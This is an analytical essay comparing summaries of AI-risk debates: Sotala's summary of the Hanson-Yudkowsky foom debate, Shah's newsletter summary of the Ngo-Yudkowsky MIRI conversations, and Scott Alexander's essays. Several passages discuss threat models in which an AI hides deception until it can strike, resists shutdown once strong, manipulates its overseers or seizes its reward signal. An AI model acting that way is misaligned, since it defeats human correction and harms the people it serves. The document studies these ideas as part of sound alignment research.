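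The new order also affects who seems to bear the burden of proof. Blog readers first read Hanson's question about what would convince an investor to believe in UberTool, his imaginary company. That question puts the burden on whoever has the plan. Six days later, in "Setting the Stage", Hanson wrote that it was "up to him to show us", meaning that Yudkowsky had to explain why his abstractions made a sudden, superpowerful AI likely. Yudkowsky's main post on recursive self-improvement appeared almost two weeks later, on 1 December.

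In Sotala's version, Yudkowsky's argument comes first and fills about eighteen pages. UberTool appears 29 pages into the chapter, past the halfway point. Sotala leaves out Hanson's remark about who has to show what, but keeps a milder form of his demand, the claim that there is little reason to believe theories Yudkowsky can't connect to the historical record. The phrase "burden of proof" appears once, near the end, when Yudkowsky complains that Hanson holds him to a stricter standard than he applies to himself.

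This partly suits Hanson, who wanted roughly what happens in a formal debate, where the side that proposes something speaks first and has to make its case. But it also favors Yudkowsky, because readers have spent eighteen pages learning to think with the concept of optimization power by the time Hanson objects to it. The overview reduces this effect by including a paragraph on Hanson's doubts about the concept.

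Some of the imbalance in length comes from the debate itself. By the e-book's page numbers, Yudkowsky's posts and the comments under them take up about 250 pages and Hanson's about 150, although Hanson wrote two more posts than Yudkowsky. Sotala also divided the last word fairly, with Hanson finishing four of the seven sections or subsections in which the two men answer each other.

### What happened to the cruxes

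The table compares the chapter with what the two participants had said they disagreed about.

| Point of disagreement | What Sotala does with it |
|---|---|
| Whether one small project could outgrow the rest of the world | Gives it a section and reports that Hanson thinks it the greatest disagreement |
| Whether architecture or content matters more in a mind | Gives it a section and returns to it in the wrap-up |
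| Whether abstractions need testing on familiar cases | Gives it a heading of its own |
| How far each man relies on his own analysis | Merges it with the dispute over abstractions |
| Whether recursion makes an AI different from Engelbart's tools | Splits it between Yudkowsky's case and his reply about UberTool |
| Whether improvements get harder to find near the human level | Splits it between the section on self-improvement and the last paragraph |
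| Whether economists wrongly treat minds as black boxes | Keeps it, mostly in Yudkowsky's words |
| How fast a foom has to be | Keeps the week and leaves out the two years |
| Who would choose the AI's values, and whether others would see the project as an act of war | Leaves it out |
| Why two people who aim to be rational still disagree | Leaves it out |

The heading "The Issue of Abstractions" gives this dispute more prominence than Yudkowsky thought it deserved, since he doubted that he and Hanson really disagreed about the rule. Under it, Sotala brings together passages that are nearly a hundred pages apart in the e-book. Hanson asks for concepts that a community has already found useful, Yudkowsky answers that economists have tested theirs only on humans, and Hanson replies that every model is unrealistic in some ways. Putting these replies together may be the most useful thing in the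 chapter, because readers of the posts have to find them for themselves.

The heading "Questioning Optimization Power" still understates Hanson's point, because it makes it look like an objection to one of Yudkowsky's concepts. Hanson had said that his differences with Yudkowsky arose "at a deeper level" from the kinds of abstraction they relied on. Sotala also omits the two men's attempt to find a referee. In the comments under a post of 8 December, Yudkowsky suggested asking the economist James Miller which parts of each model counted as vetted. Hanson instead proposed his colleague Garrett Jones, who specialised in intelligence and growth.

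The largest omission is the dispute over values. In the wrap-up, Sotala quotes Hanson's account of what Yudkowsky feared and planned, ending with the plan to design an AI with good values and persuade developers to adopt it. He leaves out the next sentence, in which Hanson says that this is not a choice to make lightly, because most people who thought the plan could succeed would see it as an act of war. Sotala describes neither this accusation nor Yudkowsky's defence of the plan, which took up most of Yudkowsky's closing post. He does cover a related argument, over whether selfish AIs would keep the institutions that protect humans, but that argument concerns what AIs would do if nobody had given them good values.

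Sotala reports Yudkowsky's argument that an AI able to improve itself to superintelligence will probably take less than a week or more than a century. He leaves out Yudkowsky's warning that this was "a pretty naive version of the timescale story" and his statement two days later that a foom lasting two years would serve the argument just as well. Sotala does report elsewhere that Yudkowsky thought nobody could say exactly how quickly it would happen. But readers are likely to remember the week, which makes Yudkowsky's position look easier to refute than it was.

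Small changes of wording matter too. In "Setting the Stage", Hanson guessed at Yudkowsky's probability for a sudden takeover by a single AI, writing that "he seems to put it as over 10%". In Sotala's version, this became "Yudkowsky puts the probability at more than 10%". In a printed comment under Hanson's post, Yudkowsky credits I. J. Good with the basic idea and doesn't mention the number. A reader of Sotala's version could therefore quote Hanson's guess as Yudkowsky's own forecast.

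The UberTool example changes in a similar way. Hanson ends his original post by asking "just what exactly would it take to convince you" that the company had even a tiny chance. Sotala writes that Hanson "notes that such claims would not seem very plausible for most people". That is a fair guess at what Hanson expected readers to think, but the summary replaces his question about what evidence would convince them with the conclusion that most people would find the claims implausible.

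Elsewhere Sotala leaves out Hanson's sharper remarks. When Yudkowsky pointed out how many tiny physical intervals fit into a week, Hanson compared himself to a woman in a Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. Sotala writes that Hanson "finds this unpersuasive". Sotala also omits Hanson's remark in the same post that there was "just not much there". These changes make the chapter more pleasant to read, but they hide how little Hanson thought of the case by the end.

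The unmarked quotations cause a different problem, which is that readers can mistake Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views for Sotala's. In the section on history, a passage that starts as a report of Hanson's view goes on to say that Yudkowsky's choice of causes "seems wrong". Fourteen pages later, the chapter says it "does not seem at all implausible" that one AI could outperform "six billion people flapping their lips at each other". Both sentences are in the narrator's voice. Taken literally, they mean that Sotala agrees with Hanson about the past and with Yudkowsky about the future, so anyone quoting the chapter needs to check whose view a sentence expresses.

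### How readers received it

Most of the surviving comments on the draft express gratitude. One reader had tried to follow the debate a few times, found it difficult, and called the summary very helpful. Another recommended doing character voices, with Yudkowsky as Harry Potter talking to Dumbledore.

A third commenter recommended it to people following the rerun of the old posts then running on LessWrong, finding it much more manageable than the posts and thinking it left out nothing important "that I noticed". Someone reading the originals at the time could judge this better than most, but the disagreement over values is concentrated in the last posts, which the rerun may not have reached.

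Häggström read the whole e-book before reviewing it in October 2013. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, he called the summary "competent and fair" but said it added very little to the actual debate. A summary shouldn't add anything, though, and new arguments would have been especially unwelcome in this one because, under the note at the head of the chapter, readers are supposed to credit every idea to its original author. Häggström also came to the chapter after 500 pages of the debate, when he had no use for a shorter version. His complaint is about where MIRI put the summary. At the front of the book, it would have helped people decide what to read.

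His point is stronger if the chapter was supposed to contain analysis, as Muehlhauser had asked. Sotala labels only two passages "Analysis", both shorter than a page. In the first, he questions Yudkowsky's claim that evolution searches cumulatively while star formation does not. He points out that stars form out of matter that earlier processes left behind, so one could call star formation cumulative too, and he says the distinction needs to be more rigorous.

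The second passage uses Amdahl's law from computer science to work out how much a group gains by improving one of its abilities. If a fraction f of the group's performance depends on an ability, and that ability becomes n times better, overall performance rises by a factor of 1/[(1 − f) + f/n]. However large n becomes, the factor can't exceed 1/(1 − f), because the rest of the work goes no faster. A group that does more of its own work therefore has more to gain from its own inventions, which is why Yudkowsky thinks a self-sufficient AI project could pull ahead.

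The formula also helps with a question in Häggström's review. Hanson had asked why Engelbart's tools had not set off an explosion, and a natural answer is that writing is only a small part of research. Häggström supposed that a word processor affects 2% of the work and an AI's own thinking 90%, and wondered whether this was really a difference in kind. By Amdahl's law, a perfect word processor would speed up research by about 2%, while infinitely fast thinking would speed it up tenfold. The difference in size is huge, but the process still stalls unless the AI can also improve the remaining tenth. Häggström thought it might, then asked why the same reasoning would not apply to word processing. He was not sure that Yudkowsky had answered Hanson conclusively.

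Häggström's short review interprets the debate more than Sotala's chapter does. He thought the main difference was that Hanson extrapolates from past trends, while Yudkowsky combines explanations of how things work to deduce something nobody has seen. As a statistician, he found Hanson's handful of growth jumps too small a data set. He enjoyed a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote to show that unprecedented things happen, but it reminded him of cranks who point out that people laughed at Galileo too.

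These are useful observations, but they come from a reader who said he found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing. He also likened Hanson's method to that of climate change deniers, though he admitted that this was grossly unfair. Sotala avoids this kind of slant by not judging the arguments, but his readers have to work out for themselves which ones are good.

### The participants' own restatements

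Hanson and Yudkowsky each restated the debate within about three months of the date on Sotala's chapter. Hanson's post "Foom Debate, Again", from 18 February 2013, is a few pages long. In it, he answers a comment in which Yudkowsky accused him of treating the farming and industrial revolutions as the "one true analogy" for AI. Hanson did not accept that description and wrote that past jumps in growth offer a "useful, if weak, data-driven prior" about how often such events happen and how evenly the gains spread.

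Hanson's argument in this form is that dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, yet the growth rate has made only three sudden and lasting jumps. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more factor, so it is unlikely to cause a fourth jump unless the concepts economists use to study growth give some reason to think it special. Hanson says this is what he meant by his warning about unvetted abstractions, which supports Sotala's decision to give that dispute a heading.

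In his July 2011 account of the Jane Street debate, however, Hanson named a different key issue: how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He listed six of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting such insights, answered each, and gave five reasons of his own for thinking them rare. Almost none of this is in the 2013 post, so someone who read only that post would miss a crux both men had accepted. The post also presents Yudkowsky as claiming that the AI would take over within a short time, such as a weekend, though he had said more than four years earlier that two years would be enough.

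Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", from May 2013, puts the disagreement into terms closer to Hanson's field. It asks what returns an AI would get from investing its thinking in larger brains, faster brains or better designs for minds. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down a curve for these returns and say which past observations would prove it wrong. The evidence could include the evolution of human ancestors, the progress of computer chips and the record of chess programs. Hanson had been asking for this kind of test, and Sotala's chapter does not include one.

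The report is less even-handed as a summary. Yudkowsky separates an intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup, and puts Hanson's model of brain emulations in the second category. That model predicts an economy that doubles in months, but contains no agent smarter than any existing human. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes Hanson's forecast seem to address a different question, while Sotala's version presents the two forecasts as competing.

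Häggström much preferred Yudkowsky's report to Sotala's summary because it was more rigorous and included ideas Yudkowsky had after the debates. Those later ideas are a drawback for someone who wants to know what Yudkowsky argued in 2008, as is the report's length, nearly three times that of Sotala's chapter.

Hanson restated his side in his later book *The Age of Em*. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned Sotala's summary, reproduces a passage from the book on his website. In it, Hanson compares the local intelligence explosion to a "super-villain comic book plot", in which a lone genius builds a genius AI that invents super-weapons in its secret lair. He had made much the same joke about James Bond at Jane Street, but Sotala left it out of the summary. Hanson also claims that many arguments make the scenario unlikely, and he cites the e-book of the debate as support, though Yudkowsky's posts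 take up more of the debate there than Hanson's.

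## What did the participants correct when they were shown a summary?

On 6 November 2021, Shah emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky his draft summary of their conversation for the Alignment Newsletter and asked whether he had misrepresented them. He remarked that conversation is a lot harder to summarise accurately than blog posts or papers. Both replied within three hours. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) contains the draft with the comments on it, followed by chats from three days that November in which Shah and Yudkowsky tried to work out what they still disagreed about.

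### The draft

Shah reduced Yudkowsky's case to four steps:

1. People will keep improving AI until they reach AGI (artificial general intelligence). Then either the world ends, or someone uses the AI for a pivotal act before a careless developer ends it.
2. Both outcomes require plans that change the world. The simplest way to get such plans, and so the one developers will find first, is consequentialist planning. Long lists of shallow heuristics, which is how Shah described current deep learning systems, are unlikely to be enough.
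3. Developers select systems that do impressive things, and this will eventually produce consequentialist planners. The selection does not constrain the goals of their plans, and most goals give a planner reasons to survive and gain power, which would lead to human extinction. Catastrophe is therefore likely unless someone finds a way to constrain the goals.
4. None of the methods people have suggested seems to prevent this.

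He gave Ngo five replies. People might save the world with narrow AI, for example by having it do alignment research. They might build a general AI that states plans without executing them. They might constrain how a planner reasons. They might build a planner that pursues properties of its plans, such as deference to a user, rather than outcomes in the world. They might also agree not to use the riskiest systems, though the debate hardly covered that.

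In the draft, Yudkowsky says it is plausible but unlikely that narrow AI could do alignment research, because shallow heuristics probably won't scale that far. He thinks a system that only states plans might be only a small improvement, because the plan itself is risky. He accepts that constrained or deferential planners are possible, but says they are hard to build because the restrictions weaken the planning.

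Shah's own opinion began with what he called "violent agreement". He accepted that high-impact plans need consequentialist reasoning, that people will build AI that does it, and that this is frightening. But he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky, for three reasons. First, partial measures like Ngo's raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes lethal. For instance, if an AI only states its plans, a plan that kills everyone has to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't see where it leads. Shah thought such measures might well keep AI from being lethal until it was capable enough for a pivotal act. Second, he saw a real chance that an AI's planning would serve a good enough goal without much alignment work. Third, he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest actions.

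### The corrections

Yudkowsky first objected to the phrase "main argument", because he had chosen his answers to suit Ngo's questions. In a note at the top of the first log that he and Ngo published, he likewise asked all readers to replace "Eliezer's main reply is" with "Eliezer replied that". He explained that "replied that" reports what a reader saw, while "main reply" is a guess about his state of mind. He expected summaries to be a major way for the dialogue to spread, and wrote that requests placed later in the text had not worked. If the timestamps share a time zone, he wrote the note about an hour and a half after Shah's email.

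This was an error of emphasis, but correcting it left the argument's role unclear. Shah replied that readers need to know whether it is one of several independent arguments, so that refuting it would hardly matter to Yudkowsky, or his main argument with some emphases meant for Ngo. Yudkowsky did not say which in the published exchange, so a reader who learns only that the four steps are his argument "in this dialogue" can't tell whether refuting them would change his mind.

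Other corrections concerned vocabulary. Yudkowsky said that the phrase about finding a way to constrain goals did not fit his "ontology", the basic categories he thinks in. He objected that it ruled out a large part of the possible solutions by implying that constraining goals is the only way out. He suggested saying that catastrophe should be expected "by default". He also thought it was confused to say that a plan could be dangerous even if no "agent" had wanted its goal. He would have told people who got stuck on the word "agent" to drop it.

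Ngo mainly asked to change the term "narrow AI". He meant any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including an oracle (an AGI that only answers questions). The draft's term suggests specialised tools such as chess programs, which would make his proposal look much weaker than it was. He pointed out that humans are general intelligences but can't individually destroy the world, so a system can be general without being that dangerous.

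The errors of content were more serious. Yudkowsky rejected the word "plausible" for safe alignment-research AI, and he also replaced the reason Shah had attributed to him. In Shah's draft, he doubts that shallow systems will ever be good enough at the work. In his correction, he says that any system good enough to matter is dangerous because the work itself takes lethal power, however the system does it. He compares asking for a safely weak AI that can do this work to asking for "nonwet water". If a narrow-looking system turned out to be brilliant at alignment research, the draft's reasoning would imply that Yudkowsky had been wrong, whereas his own reasoning would imply that the system was dangerous.

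Shah took the word "plausible" from Yudkowsky, who had called the idea one of the more plausible miracles that anyone could specify in advance. Shah conceded that this still made it a miracle.

Ngo found the other substantive error. Shah had written that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because humans would carry out the helpful plans and not the destructive ones. Ngo did not endorse this, and thought plenty of humans would use narrow AI for things that could destroy the world. Shah had introduced the sentence with "We might say", so he was probably filling in a step he thought the argument needed. This step was easy to attack, and a critic who knew only the draft would have mistaken it for Ngo's view.

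Finally, Yudkowsky thought Shah had stated one of Yudkowsky's replies too weakly. He said that if an AI's plans were powerful enough for humans to save the world with them, having the AI state them without executing them was not a significant improvement. If the plans were too weak for that, he considered the AI strategically equivalent to a rock. The record partly supports Shah. On 8 September, Yudkowsky had told Ngo that a planner concerned only with hypothetical situations might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". The day after Shah's email, Soares said that merely outputting plans does "very little (not nothing, but very little)", which is close to what Shah had written.

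### What Shah published

The finished summary appeared about eleven weeks later in the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022). Shah had acted on all eight objections to particular wordings.

| Draft | Who objected | Kind of error | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's "main argument" | Yudkowsky | Emphasis | "His argument in this dialogue" |
| Catastrophe unless someone constrains the goals | Yudkowsky | Vocabulary, partly content | Catastrophe "by default" |
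| Narrow AI doing alignment research is plausible but probably won't scale | Yudkowsky | Content and strength | AI that helps enough to matter is almost certainly already dangerous |
| Only stating plans might be a small improvement | Yudkowsky | Strength | Cut |
| Dangerous even if no "agent" wanted the goal | Yudkowsky | Vocabulary | Cut |
| "Narrow AI" | Ngo | Vocabulary | AI without world-destroying intelligence and agency |
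| Humans would carry out helpful plans but not destructive ones | Ngo | Content | Cut |
| Plans that aim at properties of plans, not at outcomes | Ngo | Strength | Plans with properties that "aren't just about outcomes" |

After Yudkowsky's comment about ontology, Shah asked whether he should also change the sentence saying that selection "does not constrain the goals", since the argument seemed to need something like it. He got no direct answer and kept the sentence.

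He also left the first step as it was, although Ngo had suggested describing Yudkowsky's concern as a level of general intelligence that leads to destruction. In the published version, the world either ends or gets its pivotal act when it reaches AGI. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that an AGI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. Even in the best case, he expected only three months to two years in which a few groups had AGI and could choose not to scale it up to a lethal level. The published step leaves out this interval, which is when a pivotal act would have to happen.

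Shah titled the issue "Disagreements between alignment 'optimists' and 'pessimists'". The draft had called Yudkowsky pessimistic and Shah optimistic relative to him, but the title divides people into two camps. The quotation marks around the labels suggest that Shah had reservations about them. "Optimist" needed qualifying in his case, because he had told Yudkowsky that he did not think most of the proposals they discussed were safe, only that they were "not overwhelmingly likely to be unsafe".

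The title fits the issue's other main item, on Christiano and Yudkowsky's takeoff debate, even less well, because Christiano had said that a gradual takeoff was no reason for optimism about alignment. Shah thought the two had mostly talked past each other, so he left out their replies to each other and listed ideas behind a "discontinuous" view and a "continuous" one. On the discontinuous view, a project with 19 of its 20 parts in place may have little impact until the last one arrives. An AI that can hide only 95% of its deception will not attempt any, and will strike once it can hide all of it. On the continuous view, a measure that many people are working hard to improve tends to rise smoothly, and poor versions of useful products come before good ones.

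This way of summarising makes misquotation less likely, but it doesn't show what the argument was about. Shah believed all of the listed ideas to some degree and was not sure that either man would strongly reject any of them. He presumed that they disagreed about other claims neither had yet made explicit.

### The running summaries

Ngo had a similar problem in September. After the first session, he wrote up the main points in a shared document and labelled each one to show whose view it was and who had summarised it, as in "Eliezer, summarized by Richard". The labels made it clear that these were paraphrases, which are easy to mistake for quotations in Sotala's chapter on the 2008 debate.

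One sentence still took Ngo three attempts. He first had Yudkowsky say that "our alignment techniques will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to "lying down and dying", because he was describing the present course, not predicting failure whatever people did. Ngo changed the wording to "very far from adequate", but Yudkowsky raised the same objection because the sentence still said "will". Yudkowsky accepted it after Ngo added "on our current trajectory".

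Ngo had overstated Yudkowsky's forecast, while Shah understated his rejection of a particular rescue plan. The corrections are consistent because Yudkowsky's forecast depended on what people went on to do, but he was close to certain that the usual proposals would not work as described. In November, Ngo noticed that he kept saying "oh so you think X is impossible" and Yudkowsky kept answering that it was possible but very hard. Yudkowsky added that the hard part was doing it correctly on the first try, when a failed attempt kills you.

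Yudkowsky's other correction concerned Ngo's statement that there was a deep connection between solving intellectual problems and taking over the world. He replied that intellectual problems were not special, and that by default the same was true of chipping flint handaxes, if one learned to do it in a very general way. Ngo had brought his own distinction between intellectual and practical tasks into his summary of Yudkowsky, who rejected it. Shah made much the same mistake with his phrase about constraining goals.

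Ngo did most of the summarising. When he asked Yudkowsky to summarise his position in return, Yudkowsky was not sure he could do so "in a non-straw way". Yudkowsky could not see why Ngo thought they could learn much about AI solving alignment from AI proving theorems.

Soares, who also wrote running summaries for the log, looked for the point of disagreement more than for each side's reasons. During the first break, he suggested that the crux was near the question of whether systems capable of a pivotal act would by default use their outputs to optimise the future. Ngo agreed only for the pivotal act of doing better alignment research, and perhaps some others. Soares's version is easier to remember than Ngo's paragraphs, but it leaves out why each side held its view.

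At least one reader, the owner of the Issawiki page on the MIRI conversations, preferred his approach. The page's notes on a later talk list two questions Soares raised as the main cruxes: whether "non-scary" AI could end the period of acute risk, and whether there will be a long stretch of "pre-scary" AI to study. The owner found that talk frustrating and wished Soares had been more heavy-handed in keeping the two speakers to specifics.

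### Abstract hopes and abstract dooms

Shah ended his draft by wishing the debate had focused on whether narrow AI could do better alignment research, since this seemed "like a major crux". Yudkowsky replied in chat that afternoon that optimists' proposals in general sounded good only as long as they stayed abstract. He thought someone proposing an AI that just helps humans could picture it handing over complete recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, and giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is, without noticing that these are different machines. He asked Shah what a safely narrow AI helping with alignment research would actually do.

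Shah said this didn't describe him, and that he had the same trouble with stories of doom. He could follow the part in which a misaligned AI designs a pathogen or nanotechnology, but he found the stories vague about how people had built the AI and why it was misaligned enough to cause extinction. He thought that simple concrete stories about the future are wrong and complicated ones don't sound plausible, whether they end in safety or disaster.

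He gave three examples anyway. An AI assistant could inspect a neural network and give its parts names that people understand. It could rewrite the network as readable code. It could also search for inputs that make another AI behave badly, which developers could then use for training or testing.

Yudkowsky said he could produce any number of such ideas. If one in twenty worked, as usual, testing sixty of his own would yield three successes. He still expected the world to end, because a clearer view of a network would give people better evidence that it was planning to kill them, but not a way to stop it. He then distinguished three meanings of "AIs helping us with alignment." A very smart AI could hand over a textbook from the future, which would be powerful but would kill everyone. An AI could help with literature reviews, which would be safe but too weak to matter. Researchers could also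 try new training tricks for translating networks into human language, which had always been the plan, but he did not expect this to be enough.

Shah meant the training tricks. He accepted the distinction as useful and found it revealing that "this is not in fact the crux of disagreement". Both men thought AI could give researchers some help of this kind, but they disagreed about how much it would achieve. In a recap the next day, Shah said the crux was instead how difficult alignment is. Soares doubted that too, because he was not convinced Shah understood which problems worried Yudkowsky, and he challenged Shah to state them.

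Shah's answer was probably the most successful summary of MIRI's view in the exchange. He wrote that the main problem is getting an AI to care about what people would really want. Developers can't train on that directly because they can't compute it. Even if they could, the AI might learn some other objective that matched it in training but diverged from it later, for example when building nanosystems. Unreadable networks, competition between developers, public misunderstanding and a fast takeoff make this harder. Soares called the summary "Passable" and said it omitted, for example, the danger of failing on the first real try.

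None of this appeared in Shah's published opinion. In January he still wrote that alignment research by AI "seems like a major crux", changing only "narrow AI" to "non-scary AI". Readers of the Alignment Newsletter Podcast text could not tell that he had said otherwise to Yudkowsky on the day he sent the draft.

Yudkowsky also tried to make his own story concrete by imagining developers who scale up something like MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns to plan in games, and train it on video games, text, puzzles and robot tasks. While people argued about whether to let the system trade stocks, it would start manipulating those people. When Shah asked what had caused that, Yudkowsky answered that its planning and its understanding of the humans behind the text had each passed a threshold, so planning around people would come as naturally as planning around the enemies in Super Mario. Shah thought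 something like this would happen eventually, though perhaps not so fast, and did not find it "particularly cruxy".

On 13 November, Shah asked which misaligned goal the system would pursue. Yudkowsky said this would be very hard to guess in advance, just as nobody could have predicted what humans would be like from knowing that evolution selects for reproductive success. He offered to make up some "weird false specifics", but Shah decided that these would not change his mind much.

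Shah then described a training method called debate, in which two copies of a network answer a question and argue, and a human judge rewards the better answer. The questions would start with theorems and facts and work up to the next step in a pivotal act. Yudkowsky did not believe systems trained only on text would learn to do this before something more dangerous arrived, but he conceded that Shah had been more concrete than he had ever gotten Christiano to be.

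Yudkowsky's complaint therefore holds for the phrase "AI helping with alignment", which covered several different proposals, but not for optimists in general. Once Shah gave details, Yudkowsky first objected that debate would not work in time, not that the details exposed a hidden danger. Shah's counter-complaint also identified a real gap, since the MuZero story explained how an AI might become able to manipulate people but not what the AI would want.

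### Two meanings of corrigibility

The longest misunderstanding between Shah and Yudkowsky was about the word "corrigibility", which both had used for years. Shah doubted Yudkowsky's claim that corrigibility goes against the nature of powerful planning, and offered cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as a counterexample. In CIRL, an AI is uncertain about its true objective and treats human behaviour as evidence of what that objective is. Shah pointed out that such an AI would ask people what they wanted and be careful about irreversible actions while it was still learning.

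Yudkowsky said he would do the same if he woke up in an alien world, and that he was not corrigible. He said that once a CIRL agent had learned enough, it would stop listening to objections and would not let anyone shut it down. Shah agreed about the shutdown. Yudkowsky then endorsed a restatement by Soares, who said that if someone had a bug-free CIRL agent that really did converge on what is good, they could simply run it. Soares said corrigibility is for surviving a civilisation's "inability to do the job right on the first try".

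Shah now saw that he had been using the word differently. To him, corrigibility meant that designers specify how an AI should find out what to aim for, so that they don't have to specify the aim. His former colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had treated MIRI's and Christiano's versions as two concepts, and he had fallen out of the habit. Yudkowsky said he had invented the concept and picked the name from suggestions. He wanted the word to mean whatever motives would keep a system from wanting to kill its makers after they had built it slightly wrong. He looked at the Christiano essay Shah had in mind and thought Christiano meant about the same thing.

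By the next day, Shah had changed his diagnosis. He had associated MIRI with constraining an AI from outside, and Christiano with building an AI that learns people's preferences and accepts correction. He now believed that everyone had meant the second approach but disagreed about whether its purpose was to survive failures or to "dial in on goodness". Soares found Christiano's version, as Shah described it, a little closer to his own, but was not confident that communication had occurred. A young, weak AI might accept corrections because it was corrigible, because it was pursuing goodness, or because it was pursuing something else and calculated that refusing was riskier. CIRL fails Soares's test because it stops accepting corrections when it is "old and strong".

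Yudkowsky did not find Shah's new distinction useful either. He listed four safety techniques, including penalising large impacts and limiting how hard a system searches, and argued that one could describe either all four or only two of them as dialling in on goodness. The "two meanings" were Shah's explanation of the confusion, and Yudkowsky, who had invented the concept of corrigibility, did not adopt them. The newsletter gives corrigibility as an example of something Ngo hoped to build but does not define it, so a reader who shared Shah's earlier understanding could easily take CIRL as a case of it.

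The discussion clarified Yudkowsky's objection. Shah had thought Yudkowsky considered it impossible in principle for a consistent planner to learn what people want. Yudkowsky said that if there were any simple reason for that, he would have noticed it in 2001, when he wrote down much the same idea as CIRL. His objection was that nobody knew how to make an AI care about the right target, even when the target was a process of learning what to want.

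Shah had also misread Yudkowsky in a way that had not come up in the emails. He thought Yudkowsky meant that any plan capable of building nanosystems is dangerous, whoever writes it. That seemed obviously false to him, so he asked whether a sufficiently enhanced human could write a safe plan to help an alien civilisation. Soares said he would be able to but would not want to, and Yudkowsky gave a similar answer. Shah then understood the point to be that reading a plan gives no extra protection, because a misaligned superintelligence would choose one that looked convincing and still served its own ends. The published summary keeps the words "It is the plan itself that is risky", which neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky had objected to. The next clause limits the claim to plans for a goal nobody intended, but a reader who remembers only the opening words will repeat Shah's mistake.

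### Why would the goals be wrong?

By the end of the last chat, Shah was willing to assume that a powerful AI would plan towards targets, have knowledge of the world that carried over to new situations, and be able to cause a catastrophe. He still wanted to know why it would have a misaligned goal. He felt that Yudkowsky's answers were circular because they kept describing what a capable planner would do if it already had one. Shah could think of several better arguments, such as that few possible goals are good ones, or that an AI might behave well in training and turn on people later. He asked whether these were what Yudkowsky had in mind.

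Yudkowsky had run out of energy, but he answered in a later follow-up because he was unhappy for the series to stop with a major question open. He argued that training on a precise objective produces a system whose own aims only happened to fit that objective under the training conditions. When the system becomes powerful enough to act in very different conditions, its abilities carry over much further than that fit does. Humans, for example, built Moon rockets without caring much about their genetic fitness.

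The other reason is that developers can't show an AI the real objective. If people rate events as good or bad, their ratings will reflect human errors, including known biases about things like gains and losses. An AI that learned exactly what produces the ratings would learn those errors too. Yudkowsky says "the fact that it was perfectly targeted would kill you", because the AI would correctly conclude that it could score higher by manipulating the raters or seizing control of the signal.

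This also comes closest to answering Shah's question about the sentence he kept. "Does not constrain the goals" suggests that training leaves an AI's goals open, so a good one would be a matter of luck. Yudkowsky's second reason is that even if training determined the goal exactly, it would be the wrong goal. MIRI published this answer only after the newsletter had gone out.

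## What did Scott Alexander's essays keep, reorder and add?

In January 2022, within days of Shah's finished summary, Scott Alexander published "Yudkowsky Contra Ngo On Agents", the first of his three essays on the MIRI conversations. It covers the opening log between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Shah had tried to state each side's case in words that both men would accept. Alexander wrote more freely, for the general readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He quotes long passages, explains them with his own examples, guesses what a participant would say next, and tells readers which arguments convinced him. An essay on biological anchors followed in February, and "Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds" in April.

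### Tools and agents

Alexander presents Ngo's side as partly repeating an argument by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology. A tool AI does one thing very well. A chess engine can't drive a car, however good it gets at chess, and it won't start learning to. An agent AI has goals and plans how to reach them. According to this argument, agents are the dangerous kind, so people should build only tools. Alexander sees that somebody else would then build an agent, so he asks whether a tool could carry out a pivotal act first, perhaps by designing nanomachines that destroy the chips other developers need.

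This gives newcomers a way into a log that has very little to help them. It also fits the observation about chess and similar successes that Ngo made at the start of his written case. Alexander illustrates it with the writer Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 speculation that a program able to beat the best chess players might prefer to study philosophy.

But a chess engine is a poor example of what Ngo was proposing. In the log, Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are "significantly less agentic". When Yudkowsky described a system that proves a theorem by memorising shallow patterns, Ngo said he meant a mind that understands mathematics, and perhaps other sciences, more deeply than people do. Ngo had objected by email to the term "narrow AI" in Shah's draft for much the same reason, but MIRI had not yet published those emails when Alexander wrote.

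Tools and agents are two kinds of machine, but Ngo was talking about degrees of agency, and his reasons had to do with training. The human genome is too small to pass on what parents know, so each person has to learn about the world from scratch. Humans also evolved in places where they had to run around surviving all day instead of solving maths problems. Ngo thought both facts had made people more agentic than they would otherwise be, and that neither applied to AI. Yudkowsky accepted the facts about humans. Ngo concluded that AIs might become much more intelligent than humans before reaching the level at which they would decide to take over the world, and that AIs in that range could help with alignment. Alexander reports this hope but leaves out the two facts behind it.

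Alexander also makes Yudkowsky sound more dismissive of tools than he was. The main question in the essay is whether tools can keep getting more powerful forever without becoming agents. Ngo is hopeful that they can, and Yudkowsky is fairly sure that they can't. In the log, Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He thought a shallow system trained by self-play might plausibly find the proof, but he denied that helping with alignment was anything like that task. He and Ngo therefore disagreed more about whether any task a tool could do would save the world than about how powerful tools could become. Alexander does get to this later, when he asks what a system advanced enough for a pivotal act but not for a disaster would look like.

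Alexander's example of a pivotal act comes from Yudkowsky, who spoke of nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. The passage Alexander quotes describes this act as powerful enough, though not the easiest to align. It leaves out Yudkowsky's explanation that he had an easier act to align in mind, and used the GPU example so that he could tell anyone who was outraged, "I don't actually plan on doing that". Ngo's candidate was an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky's answer led Ngo to mention a crux for the first time, but in the essay Ngo's candidate appears only in a thought experiment that Alexander imagines him proposing.

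In that thought experiment, someone asks an infinitely good version of GPT-3 to complete the text of a paper that solves alignment. The system seems safe because it only predicts text. Alexander answers that it could just as well complete a story about what a malevolent superintelligence would do next, so it must contain an accurate model of one. Training might then accidentally connect that model to the system's output.

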